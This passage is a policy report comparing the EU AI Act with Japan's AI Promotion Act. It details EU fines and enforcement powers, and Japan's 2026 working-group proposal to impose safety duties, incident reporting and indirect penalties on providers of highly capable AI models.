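The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* lists different caps for other breaches. The company could face up to 140 million euros (7% of turnover) for a banned practice, and up to 20 million (1%) for giving national authorities misleading information about an AI system. If the customer breaches its duties as a deployer, its cap is 15 million euros or 3% of its own turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of 100 million euros, 3% is only 3 million, so the cap is 15 million. For a small or medium-sized enterprise, or a slightly larger "small mid-cap",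 the cap is the lower figure, here 3 million.

If the company sells both the model and the screening tool, the AI Office supervises both. It can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also send a simple request, which the company may decline, much as it could decline a Japanese request under Article 16. Unlike in Japan, a false answer can bring a fine, and the AI Office can follow up with a binding decision. It can enforce that decision with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about 274,000 euros for this company.

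### Does Europe regulate while Japan promotes?

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, gives a careful version of this common summary in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. It says Japan's main goal is economic growth, while the EU's is to protect rights, health and safety. In its view, the two broadly agree on what responsible AI is but differ in how they pursue it. However, it describes the Japanese duty to cooperate as one of "reasonable efforts", which understates the Japanese wording. The common summary is correct about the powers of the state but less reliable about what companies may do.

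In the example, suppose the tool ranks women lower because most of the customer's past hires were men. Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act requires employers to give women and men equal opportunities in recruitment, whatever tool they use, and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information governs the applicants' data. Biased hiring can therefore be as illegal in Japan as in France. But these statutes apply mainly to the employer, and the AI Promotion Act does not require anyone to test the tool before it is used or tell applicants about it. An applicant who does not know that software ranked her has little reason to complain.

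Both laws also draw on the ideas of transparency, fairness, accountability, safety and human-centred AI, which the Forum traces to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The EU based its definition of AI on the OECD's, but Japan wrote its own. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with its law. A provider that declines has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, but a Japanese company has no such obligation if it doesn't follow the Guidelines.

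The EU has meanwhile eased its own rules. It postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, and acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The EU also moved AI in machinery out of the main regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. This resembles Japan's preference for sector laws, except that the EU has fixed the level of protection in advance.

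In the same regulation, however, the EU added the ninth ban and gave the AI Office more powers. The National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause, and the unchanged dates for the duties on general-purpose models support that warning.

### The case for each design

The Commission defends its design mainly by arguing that existing law gives too little protection. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether an applicant was treated unfairly. This is a good argument for duties that apply before anyone complains, although it is based on how the technology works rather than a count of victims. The Commission also feared that separate national rules would split the European market, but this concern has little relevance to Japan, which has one national legislature.

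The Japanese government argues for flexible rules, an approach known as "agile governance", partly by pointing to Japan's low private investment in AI. But investment was already low in 2023, when Japan had only soft law on AI, so strict AI rules cannot have caused it. The Forum adds that data, computing power and talent also matter to investors.

The European law has numerical thresholds, fixed fines and dozens of worked examples, but it provides less legal certainty than these suggest because companies have had to prepare without finished standards. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, argued that the law cannot work effectively without those standards, and that companies still depend on measures the Commission has yet to finish. The amendment that postponed the hiring rules took effect only six days before those rules were due to start. A Japanese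 company has less to prepare for, but it cannot tell from Japan's Act how much cooperation is enough.

The Japanese Act is cheaper to comply with for a company that sells only in Japan. The EU has tried to reduce the cost of complying with its own Act by extending the relief for small firms to small mid-caps, which the Commission expected to help another 8,250 companies. Japanese firms that operate in Europe save less from Japan's lighter law. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that a company outside the EU may be directly subject to the European rules if its tool assesses job candidates there.

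Japan can also revise its rules faster, since two ministries update the AI Guidelines for Business every year. The EU took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to pass an amendment mostly meant to simplify its Act. The EU Act still has some flexibility, because the Commission can change some parts of it alone, such as the 10^25 threshold and the list of high-risk uses.

The EU Act is designed to protect individuals better, but much of that protection has not taken effect. The law firm Steptoe notes that applicants will gain rights to notice and an explanation. Until December 2027, they depend mainly on data protection and equality law, as applicants in Japan do. Even after that, the high-risk rules will not cover a screening tool already in use unless its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

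The two laws already differ widely for the most capable models. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documentation, evaluate its model and order corrections, although the Commission does not expect its planned extra capacity for testing models before release to be ready until 2027. Japanese officials can only ask developers to cooperate. Tonomura and colleagues described this disadvantage in 2024, and the amendment outlined in November 2026 is aimed at the same kind of model.

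## The Act in use and the plan to add penalties, September 2025 to December 2026

For most of the Act's first year, the government used it for its stated purpose of promoting AI. By November 2026, a government working group was drafting binding duties for providers of the most capable models, partly because some businesses had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16.

### The AI Basic Plan and its revision

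The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's draft outline, the plan aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Officials grouped its policies under four headings: faster use of AI, stronger development at home, leadership in AI governance, and continuing change toward an AI society.

In April 2026, the Cabinet Office reproduced passages of the plan that contain two principles. The first is that Japan should promote innovation and deal with risk at the same time. The second is that it should combine domestic policy with expansion abroad, partly to reduce its "digital deficit", the amount by which its spending on foreign digital services exceeds its earnings from selling its own.

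Ministers wanted to change the plan almost at once. On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the AI Strategy Headquarters that AI was moving very fast, and asked Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible, to add a roadmap for public and private investment by the following summer. It was to cover investment targets, reform of the rules, training and data. Five working groups met on these and related subjects between February and March 2026. One also discussed how to strengthen AISI, months before anyone proposed expanding its role by law.

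By June, security had become a larger concern. The government published a draft revision that emphasised cyberattacks using AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The government planned to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers, and to support technology that detects AI-generated content. The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the public again had less than a week to comment, and asked for about a month, as it had done with the Article 13 guideline.

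The cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July 2026. One Asia Lawyers Group notes that the plan commits the government to "proactive and constant review" of its rules, including the Act. The ruling party had already moved in the same direction. In 2024 it wanted soft law with as little hard law as possible, but its "AI White Paper 2.0" of May 2026 supported combining the two, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026).

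The government also continued to promote AI, as adoption remained low in some sectors. Only 8.9% of the health, nursing care and welfare sector and 12.4% of logistics and transport had adopted generative AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Strategy Panel Presents Draft Vision of "AX" in 2030* (2026). On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, opened a new council on AI and digital reform. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that its agenda covered AI and work reserved for licensed professions, contracts involving AI agents, and the review of the Act. The government also plans to check more than 16,000 laws and other rules for obstacles to AI, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, published on 5 December. The proposed penalties are therefore a narrow exception within a policy that mostly removes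 restrictions.

### Businesses that did not cooperate

The working group wrote in its draft outline of 18 November 2026 that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the outline does not identify the businesses or the investigations.

The finding shows that the word "must" in Article 7 was not enough to get every business to cooperate. It is the most direct evidence so far on the argument that Japanese companies will follow a statutory duty even without a penalty, but it is limited. The working group did not report the number of refusals or whether the businesses were Japanese or foreign. That distinction matters because the AI Strategy Council and its study group had based their argument on the habits of companies in Japan.

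The government had also expected bad publicity to encourage cooperation, but the working group gave up that pressure, at least in this paper, by leaving out the names.

Members of the working group had mixed views of Article 16. At their first meeting, one said that voluntary information-gathering had worked in some places but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 applies to actual harm, and asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely. A third noted that sector laws apply close to the point where AI is used, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

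### The working group and its brief

The working group belongs to the expert panel that advises the AI Strategy Headquarters. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The other six members are:

- Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University
- Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo
- Atsushi Okada, a lawyer
- Keiji Tonomura, a lawyer
- Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA
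- Miho Naganuma, of the business federation Keidanren

Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada were among the five people behind the 2024 draft that would have imposed penalties on developers of foundation models.

The group's task was to review the law because highly capable AI might seriously endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. Nihon Jiji Shimbun covered the group's first three weeks in detail in *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders with Penalties for High-Performance AI* (2026) and a later report on the draft outline.

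| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 October | Members discussed the weaknesses of Article 16 and the risks of regulating too widely |
| 11 November | Six companies gave evidence, and officials presented four proposed elements of an amendment |
| 18 November | The group circulated a draft outline with five elements instead of meeting in person |
| 27 November | The government outlined a draft bill |

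At the first meeting, Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, argued that the choice was no longer simply between tighter and looser regulation. On 9 November, Takaichi told an international conference organised by the French government that Japan would review the Act and related rules. The working group therefore had the prime minister's support before it had heard from any companies.

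On 11 November the officials narrowed the subject by dividing AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and risks into specified risks and all others. Under this scheme, only specified risks from the more capable systems needed new hard law, and existing statutes and guidelines would cover everything else. The officials also gave priority to companies that provide AI as a service. Criminal and sector laws already cover many users, but few of those laws apply to providers.

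### What the companies asked for

The six companies were NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from abroad. The Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions from Sakana AI or OpenAI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes three of the other four.

Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported binding rules, with clear duties and government oversight, for developers of the most advanced models only. The duties could include reporting serious incidents and publishing or filing a risk report every six months. In return, Anthropic wanted countries to accept each other's requirements, so that one evaluation and one report would be valid everywhere. It also proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count toward the legal duty.

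Google was more cautious, advising against a rigid approach and opposing any requirements that a company must meet before offering a model. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover events such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. It also asked for the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its model's weights.

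SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese-language models, was mainly concerned that Japanese companies alone would bear the cost of compliance if the rules did not apply to services and servers abroad. It also wanted officials to request only what they needed and to avoid making companies hand over trade secrets.

The companies' positions partly reflect their interests. A large foreign developer that already reports under European or Californian law would save money if Japan accepted the same report. A Japanese developer would benefit if its foreign competitors had to follow the same rules. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, and some working group members had raised the same concern about foreign companies two weeks earlier.

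### How the new duties would work

The working group began its draft outline by rejecting a general AI law with penalties. It considered regulating AI development and use in themselves inappropriate, and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting both. It proposed new rules only for risks that existing law cannot handle or that could cause harm on an unprecedented scale.

| | The Act in December 2026 | The proposed amendment |
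|---|---|---|
| Main target | Everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Safety | No binding duty | Duty to take safety measures |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Duty to report to the government |
| Questions from officials | No penalty for refusing | Penalty for refusing |
| Inadequate safeguards | Guidance and advice | Recommendation, then an order with a penalty |
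| AISI | Evaluates the safety of models | Larger role set out in law |

Suppose a foreign developer offers a chatbot with several million users in Japan, and a security researcher finds that it will write working code for breaking into hospital networks.

Officials would first have to decide whether the developer is covered. The working group chose two types of risk. Someone could misuse AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or AI could behave in a way nobody expected. Either would have to seriously disrupt society, and the model must also be capable enough to play a central part in causing the harm. The group would consider exempting services whose design limits the danger, for instance because they do only one specialised task.

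The service must also have a certain level of use in Japan. The working group reasoned that a national law should cover only services that could cause serious harm in the country, and that companies can more easily recognise their duties if those duties depend on use in Japan. It said that foreign services meeting the test should "naturally" be covered. The chatbot in the example would very likely qualify.

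The developer would then have a duty to take safety measures. According to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese site IT Home, examples include making the model refuse questions about cyberattack methods or biological weapons and preventing it from unintentionally entering other companies' servers. The first measure would apply directly to the chatbot, while the second concerns what an AI agent does by itself, even if its user has asked for nothing harmful.

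If criminals used the chatbot to shut down a hospital, the developer would have to report it, and officials could demand information. The working group considered it essential for the government to gather information quickly when serious harm has occurred or is likely. These measures go further than Google wanted and address the complaint that Article 16 applies too late.

If officials found the safeguards inadequate, they would recommend improvements. If the developer ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and it would face a penalty if it still refused. A hospital in Japan that only used the chatbot would not be subject to these measures. A company that built the chatbot into its own product would probably avoid the full set of duties, because the working group wanted the original provider to deal with the risk.

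These duties would not cover the nude-photo app because, although it can do great harm to the children in the pictures, it does not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Officials could question its operator only under Article 16, as they can now. The same applies to a biased hiring tool. The amendment would strengthen the Act against rare disasters but leave more common harms to existing law.

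### Indirect penalties and the reported fines

The working group chose indirect penalties, which punish a company for disobeying officials but not for the underlying conduct. A developer would not commit an offence simply by releasing an unsafe model.

This partly answers the study group's earlier objection that a penal rule must define in advance exactly what it forbids. Although the duty to take "safety measures" is vague, an order can specify exactly what a company must change. The disadvantage is delay, because officials have to find the problem, make a recommendation, wait, and then issue an order, and the model may remain available throughout. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and of direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but neither is among the five elements of the draft outline.

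The draft was also unclear about when a penalty would apply. The working group's list of elements included penalties for breaching a reporting duty or an order, but its explanation referred to companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report. Reports on the later outline suggest that a penalty would apply only after an order. It is less clear whether a developer that hid a serious incident before officials asked about it could be punished at once, as the list suggests, or only after officials had demanded a report, as the explanation suggests. The difference matters because officials cannot ask about an incident they do not know about.

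*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology news site Paktechstan, reports that the plan includes fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, prison terms of up to one year for individuals, and inspections of companies' premises. False reports would also bring penalties, and the government could publicly name companies that ignored its recommendations or orders.

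These figures need confirmation. Jiji Press (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*) and Kyodo report that companies could face penalties, but neither gives an amount or mentions prison or inspections. The draft outline of 18 November had no amounts either. The figures are plausible because Japan's personal information law has the same maximum fine for companies and the same maximum prison term for individuals who disobey an order.

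If the figures are correct, the fine alone would hardly deter a large developer. In the earlier example, the EU could fine a company with 2 billion euros in turnover as much as 60 million euros. The risk of prison for a manager, or of a public finding that the company had defied an official safety order, would probably be a stronger deterrent.

### Chilling effects and enforcement abroad

Members of the working group worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. The group responded by limiting the risks and providers covered and asking for clear criteria. It also wanted the rules to match those of other countries, protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate reports. These choices adopt many of the companies' requests, but not Anthropic's suggestion of risk reports every six months.

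Much of this reassurance depends on a threshold that Japan has not yet set. Officials showed the group the European figure of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 used in California and some other American states, but did not propose a Japanese one. One member objected that the computation needed for a given ability will fall over time, so the law should also use tests of what a model can do. Such tests would track the danger more closely. Developers may find the results harder to predict, though, because they can calculate computation before training but can test a model's abilities only once it exists.

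Faisal reports that the government would designate providers based on their performance and number of users. Designation would remove most of the uncertainty, since companies would know they were covered once officials told them. It would also resemble the arrangement Tonomura and colleagues proposed in 2024.

The working group was clearer about which foreign companies the rules should cover than about how Japan would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Japanese arms, which attended the hearing, so officials can address an order to someone in the country. Jiji Press believes the drafters had these two developers in mind. A developer with no office, staff or assets in Japan could ignore an order much as it can ignore officials' questions today, and a fine would be hard to collect.

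The test of use in Japan leaves another gap, since criminals abroad could attack a Japanese hospital with a model that hardly anyone in Japan uses. Models with published weights are even harder to regulate, because anyone can download and run them without a service provider. Members raised the case of such a model whose developer is unknown, but the reported outline does not specifically address it.

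### What remains undecided

As of early December 2026, the government has published neither the capability threshold nor the number of Japanese users that would bring a provider under the law. It also has to define a serious incident, set the penalties and decide what AISI will do. Faisal reports that AISI would test models and judge whether their safeguards are adequate. AISI already evaluates models, but this role would give it a direct part in enforcement. It would need enough staff and access to models.

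The date of the bill is also open. Jiji Press reports only that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal expects it in the 2027 ordinary session, which would usually open in January. That timing fits the timetable of Kihara's council, which left detailed work on stronger AI governance until after the new year.
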